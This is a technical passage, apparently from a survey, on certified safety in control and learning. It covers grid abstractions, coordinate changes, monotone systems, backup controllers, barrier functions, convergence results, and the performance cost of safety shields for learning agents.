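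Before playing the reply, the program searches the whole game for the opponent's best answer. This one search finds the tightest of the inequalities that define SAFE(ε), so the program does not need to list the others. If the possible loss exceeds the budget, the program tries a smaller w. Because the check does not use the model, a wrong model can reduce profits but not invalidate the check.

In Leduc hold'em, another small poker game, Li and Huang set a budget of 0.15 chips per hand and played 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents. By the last fifth of the hands, the method averaged 0.21 chips per hand more than perfect play. A player who knew every opponent's strategy could have gained 1.17. A simpler method, which chose at random between perfect play and a full best response to the same model, gained 0.23, but an opponent could have won up to 2.04 chips per hand from it, almost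 14 times the budget.

In a separate test, an opponent who always made the best reply won at most 0.063 chips in expectation from any hand, exactly the loss the program had calculated. Without the budget, the average loss was 1.79. The check takes about 3 milliseconds, while computing the reply takes almost 7 seconds.

The budget applies to each hand, so a player could lose up to 120 chips in expectation over 800 hands, whereas prime-safety limits the total. Small deviations from perfect play also take a long time to detect. In a larger version of Leduc, the program found exploitable habits in none of 12 opponents after 800 hands and in four after 5,000. The method requires a game small enough to search completely, and the largest in the study had 780 distinguishable situations.

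Outside zero-sum games, an opponent pursuing its own interests may not try to harm the player, so a worst-case guarantee can be far too cautious. In Ganzfried's compromise, the *safe equilibrium*, the opponent minimises the player's payoff with probability ε and otherwise acts in its own interest. His example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With his payoffs, the player should swerve with probability 0.9 if ε is below 0.1, and always swerve if ε is above 0.1. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, as is finding a Nash equilibrium, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

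## Better grids or no grid: coping with many variables

A grid with k intervals for each of n variables has kⁿ cells, so every extra variable multiplies the work by k. The table shows how much work this takes with 100 intervals per variable and eight actions.

| Variables | Cells | Table of allowed actions | Successors | Time to enclose the successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 kilobytes | 1.3 megabytes | 27 minutes |
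| 4 | 100 million | 100 megabytes | 13 gigabytes | 6 months |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 128 terabytes | 5,000 years |

The table of allowed actions takes one byte per cell. For each cell and action, the successors take two 8-byte numbers that mark the corners of the block of cells the enclosure touches. The times assume 0.02 seconds per enclosure, JuliaReach's speed on the bouncing ball. A program can recompute successors instead of storing them. Many processors can share the work, but a thousand would still need five years for six variables.

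Some researchers keep the grid and look for ways to need fewer cells. Others replace it with a function or a fallback controller.

### Choosing better coordinates

Polar coordinates suit the circling point because the cell boundaries then run along its path instead of cutting across it. Brorholt and colleagues generalise this idea by using a function f to translate each state into new coordinates, which the grid then divides into cells. To find the successors of a cell, the program translates the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the original dynamics and translates the result into the new coordinates. The controller translates the measured state with f and looks up its cell.

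They tested the method on three systems in 2024.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before and after | Time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 and 27,300 | 2 min 41 s and 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 and 650 | 19 min and 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 and 400 | 0.51 s and 0.24 s |

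The satellite moves like the circling point but can also drift inwards or outwards by 1 per cent per step. It has to avoid several round obstacles and stay within a fixed distance of the centre. The polar grid is smaller than the square grid and more accurate around the central obstacle, where the square grid rejects a wide ring of safe states.

For the ball, the useful quantity is its mechanical energy, 9.81p + v²/2 for a mass of one kilogram at height p and velocity v. This energy changes only when the ball bounces or the controller hits it. The second coordinate also matters, because if it is height, no cell remains safe, since a rising ball and a falling one can have the same energy and height.

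The time saved in the ball example is probably smaller than it looks. The 19-minute figure appears to come from the 2023 experiment, whose grid had 3.6 million cells. Doubling the cell width in that experiment cut the time to about two minutes, so for 520,000 cells the speed-up is more likely a hundredfold than nearly a thousandfold.

No one knew of a helpful constant quantity for the pole, so the researchers looked for coordinates by experiment. On a 20 by 20 grid, the fixpoint procedure eventually removes every cell. They stopped it after three rounds, when the remaining region still had roughly the right shape, and fitted a cubic curve through its middle. Measuring angular velocity relative to this curve flattens the region, and a 20 by 20 grid is then enough. The three-round result guarantees safety for only three steps, but the researchers used it only to find the coordinates.

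The pole example also allows a larger reduction in cells, because the cart's position and speed do not affect the pole's motion. The shield can therefore ignore two of the system's four variables, which reduces the grid from 160,000 cells to 400 with 20 intervals per variable. A change of coordinates alone usually lowers the number of intervals per variable, k, but not the number of variables, n.

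The paper's soundness theorem needs a correction for functions f that give two states the same coordinates. The program accepts a cell as initially safe if every point in the cell is the image of some safe state. Suppose the safe range is [−1, 0.5] and f(x) = |x|. The cell from 0.6 to 0.7 passes because it contains the images of safe states between −0.7 and −0.6, but the unsafe state x = 0.65 also maps into it. The program should accept a cell only if no unsafe state maps into it. The problem does not affect the three shields in the table, since they give different states different coordinates.

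### Putting boundaries in the right places

The placement of cells matters a great deal even with a single variable. In the system next x = 1.5x + u + w, four cells of width 0.5 certified nothing. Four cells with boundaries at −1, −0.8, 0, 0.8 and 1 certify the whole controllable set except the point 0.8, because a push to the left from [0, 0.8) leads to [−0.6, 0.8), and the mirror image holds on the other side.

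They leave the optimiser nothing to choose, however, because each certified cell allows only one action. Further boundaries at ±0.133 and ±0.467 restore the missing choices, since not pushing is safe up to 0.467 and pushing right is safe up to 0.133. Eight well-placed cells therefore reproduce the maximally permissive strategy, apart from a few boundary points. Eight equal cells certified 94 per cent of the controllable states and rejected some actions that are safe in those states.

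We could place these boundaries only because we had already solved the problem, but a program has to find them. One approach keeps grids of several widths and uses small cells only where large ones fail. Another, *counterexample-guided refinement*, searches the finite model for a run that breaks the requirement. If the real system has no such run, the program splits the cells that the run passes through and tries again.

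Local refinement can greatly reduce the number of cells, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If fine cells are needed only along the boundary of the controllable set, there are roughly kⁿ⁻¹ of them instead of kⁿ, which is still ten billion for six variables and 100 intervals per variable.

*S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of intervals for each variable and adjusts their widths by gradient descent. For any choice of widths, a Taylor model encloses the successors of the resulting cells, so a poor choice makes the abstraction loose but never unsound.

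The program is meant to reduce how far a run of the finite model can stray from a real run within a few steps. Computing this distance exactly took between 2 and 84 seconds per grid, and the result has no usable gradient. Peper and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth estimate that takes about 0.01 seconds. The estimate's correlation with the exact worst-case distance ranged from 0.46 to 0.88.

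They compared the method with counterexample-guided refinement and with *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, which gives every cell the same shape, chosen to minimise the average number of successors. Each percentage is the share that a method could verify of the region that truly meets the requirement.

| System | Intervals per variable | Refinement | One common shape | Optimised widths |
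|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, 2 variables | 100 | 94% in 24 s | 93% in 0.3 s | 93% in 0.3 s |
| Car in a valley, 2 variables | 70 | 13% in 97 s | 17% in 14 s | 23% in 12 s |
| Car in a valley, 2 variables | 100 | 44% in 124 s | 28% in 21 s | 30% in 23 s |
| Steered vehicle, 3 variables | 50 | 23% in 32 min | 22% in 2.4 min | 25% in 2.3 min |
| Steered vehicle, 3 variables | 100 | 45% in 71 min | 81% in 19 min | 79% in 18 min |

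No method is best in every case, and Peper and colleagues suggest combining them. For the vehicle, doubling the number of intervals raised the verified share from 25 to 79 per cent, far more than optimising the widths did at either resolution, but it also multiplied the number of cells and the time by eight. These experiments check a fixed strategy. Searching for a strategy would multiply the number of enclosures by the number of actions.

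### Merging cells afterwards

Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions. Uppaal Coshy's CAAP algorithm merges them into larger boxes and stores the boxes as a decision tree. It starts with one cell and extends the box one step at a time in each direction. An extension is legal if all the cells in the box allow the same actions, the box overlaps no finished box, and it does not cut another region into a shape that isn't a box. The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, though the greedy search may not find the smallest tree.

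| System | Cells | Boxes after merging | Time to build the shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Power converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

This can make a shield small enough for a cheap embedded computer. But Brorholt and colleagues merge the cells only after solving the game on all of them, so merging saves no time or memory during synthesis. Changing coordinates can reduce the number of cells before the game is solved. Coshy needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds for the ball when energy replaced height, and merging then left 79 boxes.

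### One corner for each cell

For some systems, a program can find the worst state in a cell without enclosing anything. A system is *monotone* if increasing a state variable, the input or the disturbance never decreases any variable of the next state. Suppose also that the safe set is *lower closed*, meaning that if a state is safe, so is every state that is no larger in any variable. The worst state in a cell is then its upper corner, and the worst disturbance is the largest one.

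A car following another fits this description if "larger" means faster and closer to the car in front. In *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026) simulate one run for each cell and action, starting from the cell's upper corner under the largest disturbance, and draw a single arrow to the cell where the run ends. If the possible disturbances form several separate intervals, they draw one arrow for each interval.

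The construction is sound because the real state never exceeds the upper corner of the model's current cell. This holds at the start. If it holds at one step, monotonicity ensures that the real next state is no larger than the simulated one, which is no larger than the upper corner of its cell. So if the corners along the model's run are safe, the real run is safe too.

A second, optimistic model starts from the lower corners. If this model has no safe strategy, neither does the real system. The two models bound the true answer from both sides, which the approximate bisimulations described earlier could do only for stable systems.

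The gap between them depends on the cell widths. Let ηⱼ be the width for variable j, and let αᵢⱼ limit how fast the next value of variable i can rise with variable j. Two states in one cell then lead to values of variable i that differ by at most

αᵢ₁η₁ + αᵢ₂η₂ + … + αᵢₙηₙ.

If the cautious model yields no safe strategy, none exists for a real system with extra disturbances of this size and a safe set that is one cell narrower. An engineer can therefore choose the precision first and calculate the cell widths from it. For the car, cells of 0.25 metres by 0.25 metres per second keep the extra disturbance within 0.5 in each variable. With the resulting 16,800 cells, the certified region almost coincides with the exact one, while with 280 cells the gap is easy to see.

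Monotonicity also lets recorded data bound the next state. A transition recorded under the largest disturbance, from a state and input at least as large as those in question, gives a valid upper bound. These bounds are sound without any statistical confidence level. More data only tighten them, though tightening them can take many samples. Random sampling needs about 518,000 transitions to hit, with 90 per cent confidence, a small target region above every corner of a grid with 1,400 cells and ten inputs. In a test, 918 of 1,000 datasets of this size hit every region.

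The method still uses a full grid, and Saoud and colleagues tested it with two and three variables. Many safe sets also fail the second condition. For example, the system in which the next x is 1.5x + u + w is monotone, but its safe range is bounded on both sides, so a controller that always pushes left would drive x below −1.

Where both conditions hold, most of the grid is unnecessary. The smallest input is always the safest, which for the car means full braking. A single run with one period of the proposed action and then full braking therefore determines exactly whether the action is safe, however many variables there are. The hand-written cruise-control rule uses a similar test.

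### Keeping a way back to safety

*Backup controllers* extend this test to systems in general. The engineer supplies a backup controller and a small set S in which it can keep the system safe forever, such as the states near hovering for a drone. An action is allowed if, from every state it may lead to, the backup controller would reach S within N steps without leaving φ, whatever the disturbance. If the learner proposes any other action, the backup controller acts instead.

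This is safe if the backup controller can bring the system from its present state to S within N steps. An allowed action preserves this property by definition. If the backup controller acts, it carries out the first step of its plan, and the rest of the plan still leads to S. If the system is already in S, it stays there. The property therefore holds at every step, and every state with this property is safe.

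The number N affects how much the method can certify. In the one-dimensional system, let the backup controller push left when x exceeds 1/6, push right when x is below −1/6, and otherwise do nothing. It keeps x within ±0.35 for ever. From a larger x, the worst disturbance makes the gap between x and 0.8 grow by half at each step, so the controller can return from any x up to

0.8 − 0.45/1.5ᴺ.

This is 0.5 for N = 1, 0.667 for N = 3 and 0.792 for N = 10. Looking further ahead brings the certified region close to the controllable set, but each decision takes longer to compute.

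With six variables and eight actions, the grid in the first table needs eight trillion enclosures in advance. A backup controller needs only eight enclosures per decision, but it must compute them before the decision is due. At 0.02 seconds per period, enclosing ten periods for each of eight actions takes 1.6 seconds, while the bouncing ball's controller has to decide every 0.1 seconds. The check can be fast enough if the bounds take less computation or the system is monotone.

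The choice of backup controller also excludes safe strategies. At 15 metres per second, a car that can brake at 3 metres per second squared stops within 37.5 metres. If the backup brakes only half as hard, the car must keep 75 metres clear ahead. Even with full braking as the backup, the method rejects any manoeuvre that relies on swerving to stay safe.

### A function instead of a grid

A barrier function describes the certified set by a formula, so no program has to list cells or simulate a return to safety. A function B of the state proves certain safety if it satisfies three conditions:

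1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. For every x with B(x) ≤ 0, some action a ensures that B(x′) ≤ 0 for every x′ in δ(x, a).

Safety follows by induction. B is at most 0 at the start, and whenever it is at most 0, the third condition guarantees an action that keeps it at most 0. If a strategy always picks such an action, B never becomes positive, so by the second condition the system never reaches an unsafe state. A learner can therefore choose freely among these actions, as it would under a shield.

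For the one-dimensional system, B(x) = x² − 0.64 satisfies the third condition and certifies exactly the controllable set. A quadratic function of six variables has only 28 coefficients, while a grid with 100 intervals per variable has 10¹² cells. With 14 variables, the counts are 120 and 10²⁸.

The hard part is then proving the third condition for infinitely many states. If the system and B are polynomials, a program can try to write the relevant expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. With a fixed strategy, this is a convex optimisation problem. Laurenti and Lahijanian warn that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is true if the polynomial's degree has to grow as well. At a fixed degree of 4, it rises only from 210 for six variables to 3,060 for 14, but a suitable polynomial of that degree may not exist. A neural network can represent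 more complicated functions, but proving that it satisfies the conditions everywhere again takes exponential effort.

The shape of the function also limits what it can certify, so a method that avoids a large grid can still be conservative. For example, n separate copies of the one-dimensional system together have a cube-shaped controllable set. A bounded set of the form B ≤ 0 with quadratic B is an ellipsoid, and the largest ellipsoid inside a cube is a ball. A quadratic barrier function can therefore certify at most 79 per cent of the cube's area for two variables, 8 per cent of its volume for six, and less than 0.004 per cent for 14. The loss may not matter for a controller that stays near the centre, but the best strategy often runs close to the boundary.

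### Barriers and grids on the same problem

Even if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a barrier function B can bound the probability that a fixed strategy fails. B must never be negative and must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose B is at most η in the starting states and, from every safe state, its expected value rises by at most β ≥ 0 in one step. The probability of failure within H steps is then at most η + βH.

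To prove this, we freeze each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of B over all runs starts at no more than η and rises by at most β per step, so after H steps it is at most η + βH. B is at least 1 on failed runs and at least 0 on the others, so the share of failed runs is at most this average.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compared such functions with uncertain MDPs in 2023. Their test system is a number x that changes at each step by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.1. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The system has no control input, so the comparison only measures how close each bound is to the true value.

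| Method | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 0.828 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 0.839 |
| Barrier, neural network | 0.802 |
| Grid of 20 cells | 0.751 |
| Grid of 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.988 |

The result for degree 2 must come from the solver or its settings, because a better function of that degree, B(x) = x², is easy to find by hand. It is at least 1 outside the safe range and at most 0.0625 at the start, and each step adds the variance, 0.01, to its expected value. The probability of failure over 10 steps is therefore at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625, so the probability of staying safe is at least 0.8375. This bound is better than the one reported for degree 4 and almost as good as the one for degree 16.

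The comparison still supports the paper's main finding. The true probability of failure is 1.2 per cent. The finer grid gives an upper bound of 2.5 per cent, while the best barrier gives 16 per cent. The barrier's bound is looser because β has to cover the worst state in the safe range, and the bound adds β at every step, even for runs that stay near the centre. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the grid's bound and strategy converge to the best possible ones as the cells shrink, a guarantee that barriers of this kind lack.

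A barrier requires solving one optimisation problem, while the grid of 100 cells requires about 1,000 small linear programs for ten steps. This comparison doesn't measure running time, and the single problem can be hard. If the program has to find a strategy together with B, the problem is generally not convex, so many methods alternate between improving the strategy and improving B.

With more variables, a grid can become too large to compute and a barrier can give too loose a bound. Suppose six independent copies of the test system must all stay in range. A grid with 100 intervals per variable needs a trillion cells. The sum of the six squares is still a valid barrier and takes no effort to compute, but its upper bound on the probability of failure is 97.5 per cent, when the true value is about 7 per cent. Because the copies do not interact, each can have its own grid. Six grids of 100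 cells, 600 cells in total, bound each copy's probability of failure by 2.5 per cent, so the probability that any copy fails is at most 15 per cent.

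## How much performance caution costs

A method can certify almost every state from which safety is possible and still forbid many of the actions that lower a strategy's cost. The user cares about the resulting extra cost. A method's *loss* is the cost of the best certified strategy it finds minus the cost of the best safe strategy.

The loss is separate from the performance given up for safety itself. The traveller with the 60-minute deadline gave up seven minutes on average to be certain of arriving in time. None of that was due to approximation, because the solver handles timed games exactly.

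### Where the loss comes from

Suppose a method has produced a table of allowed actions for each cell. Four costs then matter:

- J_safe, the lowest cost of any safe strategy;
- J_table, the lowest cost of any strategy that keeps to the table;
- J_cell, the lowest cost of any strategy that keeps to the table and sees only the current cell;
- J_found, the cost of the strategy that the optimiser actually finds among these.

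The loss is then the sum of three differences:

J_found − J_safe = (J_table − J_safe) + (J_cell − J_table) + (J_found − J_cell).

The three differences measure the performance lost to wrongly forbidden actions, to using one decision rule for a whole cell, and to imperfect optimisation. If the table is sound, none of them can be negative, because each family of strategies lies inside the one before it. If the table is unsound, J_table can be lower than J_safe, and the method may seem to lose no performance because it has allowed an unsafe strategy.

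The system next x = 1.5x + u + w shows the effect of using one rule per cell. With cells of width 0.25, the table allows both u = 0 and a push to the left everywhere in [0, 0.25). Suppose the penalty at each step is the distance between 1.5x + u and 0. Pushing is then better only above x = 1/6. If the states are spread evenly over the cell, the best choice for a controller that receives only the cell is never to push, which gives an average penalty of 0.188. A controller that measures x exactly can switch at 1/6, which lowers the average to 0.146.

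This part of the loss is easy to avoid when the sensor is good enough. The safety proof requires only that the chosen action be in the table, so a learner may use the exact state to choose among the allowed actions.

### The cheap action is the first to go

Suppose each push costs 1 and *coasting*, the action u = 0, costs nothing. The controllable set is [−0.8, 0.8], so coasting is safe when 1.5|x| + 0.1 ≤ 0.8, or |x| up to about 0.467. The table below shows how much of this range allows coasting under different grids.

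| Cell width | Cells | Controllable states certified | Safe coasting range allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 94% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 100% | 86% |
| 0.125 | 16 | 94% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100% | 99% |

(The entries of 100% leave out the single point 0.8.)

The share of certified states is a poor guide to performance. Halving the width from 0.25 to 0.125 leaves that share at 94 per cent but raises the coasting range from 54 to 80 per cent. A state counts as certified if at least one action is safe there, and near the edge that action is a push. An efficient strategy needs to coast, which requires more distance from the edge.

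A finer grid can also be worse than a coarser one. Ten cells of width 0.2 do better than sixteen of width 0.125 because 0.8 is a multiple of 0.2 but not of 0.125. Splitting existing cells cannot make this table worse, since each new cell has no more successors than the cell it came from.

Most of the loss at width 0.25 comes from treating the cell [0.25, 0.5) as a unit. The grid certifies [−0.75, 0.75) as safe, and coasting from any |x| below 0.433 stays inside that set. But the cell also contains states such as 0.49, from which coasting may lead to 0.835, so the table forbids coasting throughout the cell. A controller that measures x exactly can instead check whether every successor of x lies in the certified set. This is just as safe and allows 93 per cent of the coasting range with the same eight cells, but it requires a small reachability calculation at every decision.

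The table shows how much the missing actions worsen performance when x starts at 0.3 and w is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. It gives the lowest expected number of pushes over the next few decisions for a controller that must also remain safe afterwards.

| Decisions | Best safe strategy | Cells of width 0.05 | Cells of width 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 1 |
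| 3 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 1.047 |
| 4 | 1.011 | 1.016 | 1.230 |

Over a single decision, the coarse grid forces a push that the best strategy avoids. Over three decisions, the loss nearly disappears, because a controller that coasts at first almost always has to push soon afterwards. Over four, the best safe strategy also pushes at once, since a push from 0.3 brings x close to 0 and allows coasting later. The coarse grid still loses 0.22 of a push because it cuts that coasting short. Forbidding an action does no harm where the best strategy would not have used it, so the loss from forbidding nearly half of the safe coasting range varies with the length of the task, from 6 per cent to a whole push.

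### When a finer grid removes the loss

In this example the loss shrinks as the cells get smaller. Reissig and Rungger (2017) prove in *Symbolic Optimal Control* that this happens for a large class of problems, including nonlinear systems with hard constraints. Their controller must end each run after finitely many steps, and a run that never stops has infinite cost. The controller incurs a running cost at each step and a terminal cost when it stops. Infinite costs also represent obstacles. The aim is to minimise the worst-case total cost, and V(p) is the lowest total that any controller can guarantee from state p.

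The finite model uses the same conditions as a feedback refinement relation, and it must also never underestimate a cost. Its optimal cost is then an upper bound on V, however coarse the cells. To measure how coarse they are, Reissig and Rungger define a model's *conservatism* ρ. Wherever the cost can be finite, the model must satisfy these limits:

- no cell is wider than ρ;
- every real action lies within ρ of an action in the model;
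- the model's costs exceed the highest true cost in the cell by at most ρ;
- every arrow leads to a cell within ρ of a true successor.

The theorem assumes that the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, if actions are lists of numbers) and that the set of successors of each state and action is compact too. It also assumes *upper semi-continuity*, which means that close to any state, the costs and the possible successors cannot be much worse than at the state itself, though they may be much better. Under these assumptions, the true worst-case cost of the controller built on the model tends to V(p) for every state p as ρ tends to 0. If V is continuous on a closed and bounded region, the costs converge uniformly there.

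The proof embeds all the models in one large control problem whose states are pairs (Ω, ρ) of a compact set and a number. The pair ({p}, 0) behaves exactly like the original state p, and the pair (Ω, ρ) has an optimal cost at least as high as that of the cell Ω in any model of conservatism ρ. Reissig and Rungger show that the optimal cost of the large problem is upper semi-continuous. As a cell shrinks to the point p and ρ shrinks to 0, the cell's cost therefore cannot stay above V(p) by any fixed amount. It cannot fall below V(p) either, because every model gives an upper bound on V.

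Upper semi-continuity matters when a robot could save time by driving through a gap exactly as wide as itself. No grid can certify that manoeuvre, however small its cells, so the robot would have to take a detour. The theorem excludes this case by requiring obstacles to be closed sets, so that touching a wall counts as a collision. The gap is then unsafe in the original problem too, and the best safe route also takes the detour. With closed obstacles and an open target, if success is possible from every state of a compact region, a sufficiently precise model yields a controller that succeeds from all of them.

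The result accounts for both wrongly forbidden actions and the use of one rule per cell, because the controllers observe only cells. It assumes perfect optimisation on the finite model, which is possible because that model is finite. An engineer cannot use the result to determine in advance which width is fine enough. It also concerns worst-case cost, whereas most of the learning methods above minimise average cost.

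### Intervals that never become tight

For systems with random disturbances, refinement can fail even over a few steps. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) look for a condition under which it succeeds. They want to maximise the probability that a system completes a task within T steps without leaving a safe set. The *ambiguity* of an uncertain MDP is the greatest Wasserstein distance between two possible distributions over the next cell for the same state and action. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

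If the ambiguity vanishes as the cells shrink, the model's lower and upper bounds converge to the best achievable probability, and so does the probability that the resulting controller achieves. An algorithm that keeps refining the grid therefore reaches any required precision in finite time. The theorem assumes a compact safe set, region boundaries of zero volume, finitely many actions, dynamics that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, and a bounded probability density for the next state.

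The density is needed because the probability of success can jump at the boundary of a region. A bounded density makes it unlikely that the system lands in a thin strip around the boundary, and away from that strip a small shift in the distribution changes the expected value only slightly. So the error of a single step vanishes, as does the total error after T steps, which is at most the sum of T such errors.

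A common way of computing probability intervals does not meet the condition. It divides the disturbances into small pieces and encloses the successors of a cell for each piece. The lower bound for a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose successors all land in it, and the upper bound is the total probability of the pieces that might reach it. In the one-dimensional system, coasting stretches a cell of width h to 1.5h, which is too wide to fit inside one cell, so every lower bound is 0. With all values of w again equally likely, each stretched cell touches two and a half cells on average, so the upper bounds add up to about 2.5. An opponent who respects the intervals can therefore make any group of small cells up to 2.5 times as likely as it is. From x = 0.48, coasting leads above 0.8 with probability 10 per cent, but the intervals allow 25 per cent, however small the cells.

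A *set-valued MDP* keeps more of the information by recording, for each piece of the disturbance, the whole cluster of cells that the successors may reach. The opponent can move that piece's probability only within the cluster. The clusters shrink with the cells, so the ambiguity vanishes. Gracia and Lahijanian compared the two models on a heating problem, where the temperature has to reach a range of half a degree within 20 steps. Eight refinements brought the gap between the bounds to within 2 per cent with set-valued transitions, while refinement brought no improvement with intervals.

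This failure is specific to this way of computing the intervals. If a program instead computes each transition's lowest and highest probabilities exactly, as in the earlier example with a normal disturbance, the intervals tighten as the cells shrink. An engineer whose bounds stop improving should check how the program computed its intervals before buying more memory.

### A safe state that no grid certifies

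Both convergence theorems apply to runs that end. If the system has to stay safe forever, even a perfect enclosure may not help. In the earlier example, where the state x doubles at every step and the safe range is [−1, 1], the only state that stays safe forever is 0.

A safe strategy exists, but no grid whose cells all have positive width, however small, certifies any strategy. Suppose a grid did certify some cells, and let m be the greatest distance from 0 that they reach. States in those cells close to that distance move to almost 2m, which is outside every certified cell, a contradiction.

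Refinement does work for a fixed number of steps N. The states between −1/2ᴺ and 1/2ᴺ are safe for N steps, and cells of width 1/2ᴺ are enough to certify them. But no single width works for every N, and each further step doubles the number of cells, from about 2,000 for 10 steps to about 2 billion for 30.

Like the circling point, the state 0 lacks a margin, because the smallest disturbance would make it unsafe. A strategy keeps the system in a set X with margin m if every successor lies at least m inside the edge of X. If cells have width h and the system stretches distances by at most a factor L, the successors of a cell lie within Lh/2 of those of its centre, and rounding them outwards to whole cells adds at most h. Given such a strategy, the grid therefore certifies every cell that lies in X if Lh/2 + h is at most m. In the system with factor 1.5, the controller can keep x within ±0.6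 with a margin of 0.1, so any width up to 0.057 is certain to work. Wider cells may also work, as those of width 0.25 did.

### Shielding during or after training

Experiments with learning agents suggest that imperfect optimisation causes a large part of the performance lost to caution. In their 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways of using a shield. One agent trained with the shield in place, so it chose only among allowed actions. The other trained without it but with a penalty for safety violations, and the researchers added the shield afterwards to replace any forbidden action.

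For the cruise control, the agent that trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912. Adding the shield only after training gave a cost of 11,371, or 65 per cent higher. When the shield rejects an action, it may allow several others, so the researchers also tried further training to improve the choice among them.

| Choice when the shield rejects an action | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At random among the allowed actions | 11,371 | 13.5 |
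| To keep later interventions low | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| To keep the cost low | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| By the agent's own ranking | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| None needed: trained with the shield | 6,912 | – |

The best of these choices recovers only about an eighth of the difference. The agent has learned a plan that relies on forbidden actions, and better replacements at a dozen or so moments do not give it a new one. The variant with the fewest interventions lost the most performance, so intervening less does not guarantee a smaller loss.

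Both kinds of agent obey a shield that permits the same strategies, so the gap of about 4,500 comes from how well each agent uses the permitted actions, not from safe actions that the shield forbids. An engineer who sees only the figure of 11,371 might blame the shield's caution and spend weeks on a finer grid, when retraining the agent would help more. Retraining is not always possible, for instance when a supplier delivers a finished controller.

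Brorholt and colleagues found the same order in their other case studies, including the bouncing ball, power converter and oil pump. Agents without a shield had the lowest costs when the penalty for violations was low, but broke the safety requirement.

Part of the cost difference between a shielded agent and an unsafe one comes from the safety requirement itself, which affects every safe strategy, so the unsafe agent's low cost does not show how much performance is lost to the shield. Its cost is also not a reliable lower bound for safe strategies. The optimal strategy without safety constraints would cost no more than the best safe one, but a learned agent may not be optimal. A shield can also help the learner, which no longer has to explore regions it must never enter. With the bouncing ball, the agents that trained with the shield converged faster and learned a simpler strategy.

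### The price of robustness in linear programs

Linear programming allows a cleaner comparison because a solver can find the exact optimum both with and without protection. In the NETLIB test library, which Ben-Tal and colleagues used, protecting against coefficient errors of 0.1 per cent always worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent. Without protection, errors of that size could make a solution violate a constraint by 450 per cent.

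The two figures fit together. If each coefficient aⱼ of a constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b may be wrong by 0.1 per cent, the protected constraint is

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + 0.001·(|a₁x₁| + … + |aₙxₙ|) ≤ b.

A violation of 450 per cent means that the absolute values in the bracket add up to 4,500 times b. The ordinary solution therefore balances huge positive terms against huge negative ones, and a tiny error upsets the balance. The protected constraint penalises such solutions. Adding it worsens the objective only slightly, which shows that almost equally good solutions without this fault were available.

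This result supports caution only at that level of error. Suppose a factory maximises its profit under a single limit on materials, and all the terms are positive. Protecting against a relative error of e then divides production by 1 + e. At 0.1 per cent the factory loses 0.1 per cent of its profit, but at 10 per cent it loses 9 per cent. Disturbances in control problems are often closer to 10 per cent. In the one-dimensional system, w can be a tenth of the distance from 0 to the edge of the safe range.

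The 1 per cent NETLIB figure also measures the performance given up for safety rather than the loss from approximation, because the protected linear program describes the safe decisions exactly. It shows that requiring safety can reduce performance only slightly, but not how much more performance is lost when a coarse grid replaces the safe set.

### Measuring the loss without a known optimum

The measured costs neither refute the criticism that conservatism makes certified strategies impractical nor support it in general. The coarsest grids do support it, since cells of width 0.5 certified nothing in the one-dimensional system. In NETLIB, however, safety worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent, and in the cruise control, changing the training method changed the cost by 65 per cent under the same shield. Brorholt and colleagues report no optimum for the cruise control, so 6,912 may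 be close to the best safe cost or far above it. Their shield also rests on samples, so it may allow unsafe strategies that cost less than the best safe one.

An optimistic model can take the place of the missing optimum. In the cautious grid, an action must be safe from every state in the cell. An optimistic grid requires only that it be safe from some state in the cell, whatever the disturbance. It therefore keeps every safe strategy, and the lowest cost it permits is a lower bound on J_safe. For coasting in the one-dimensional system, the two grids enclose the true limit of 0.467:

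| Cell width | Coasting certified up to | Coasting ruled out from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

An engineer who did not know the true limit could conclude from the second row that the shield allows at least 82 per cent of the safe coasting range. The first row supports a lower bound of only a third, although the true share is 54 per cent.

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, compute such bounds from above and below for systems that must reach a target while avoiding obstacles. Each state has a value that is positive if the system can succeed from there, and a larger value means a larger margin. If a cell's lower bound is positive, the system can succeed from every state in it. If its upper bound is zero or less, the system can't succeed from any state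 in it, provided that the number of actions is finite or the model accounts for the actions between the sampled ones. The program splits the remaining cells and recomputes their bounds.

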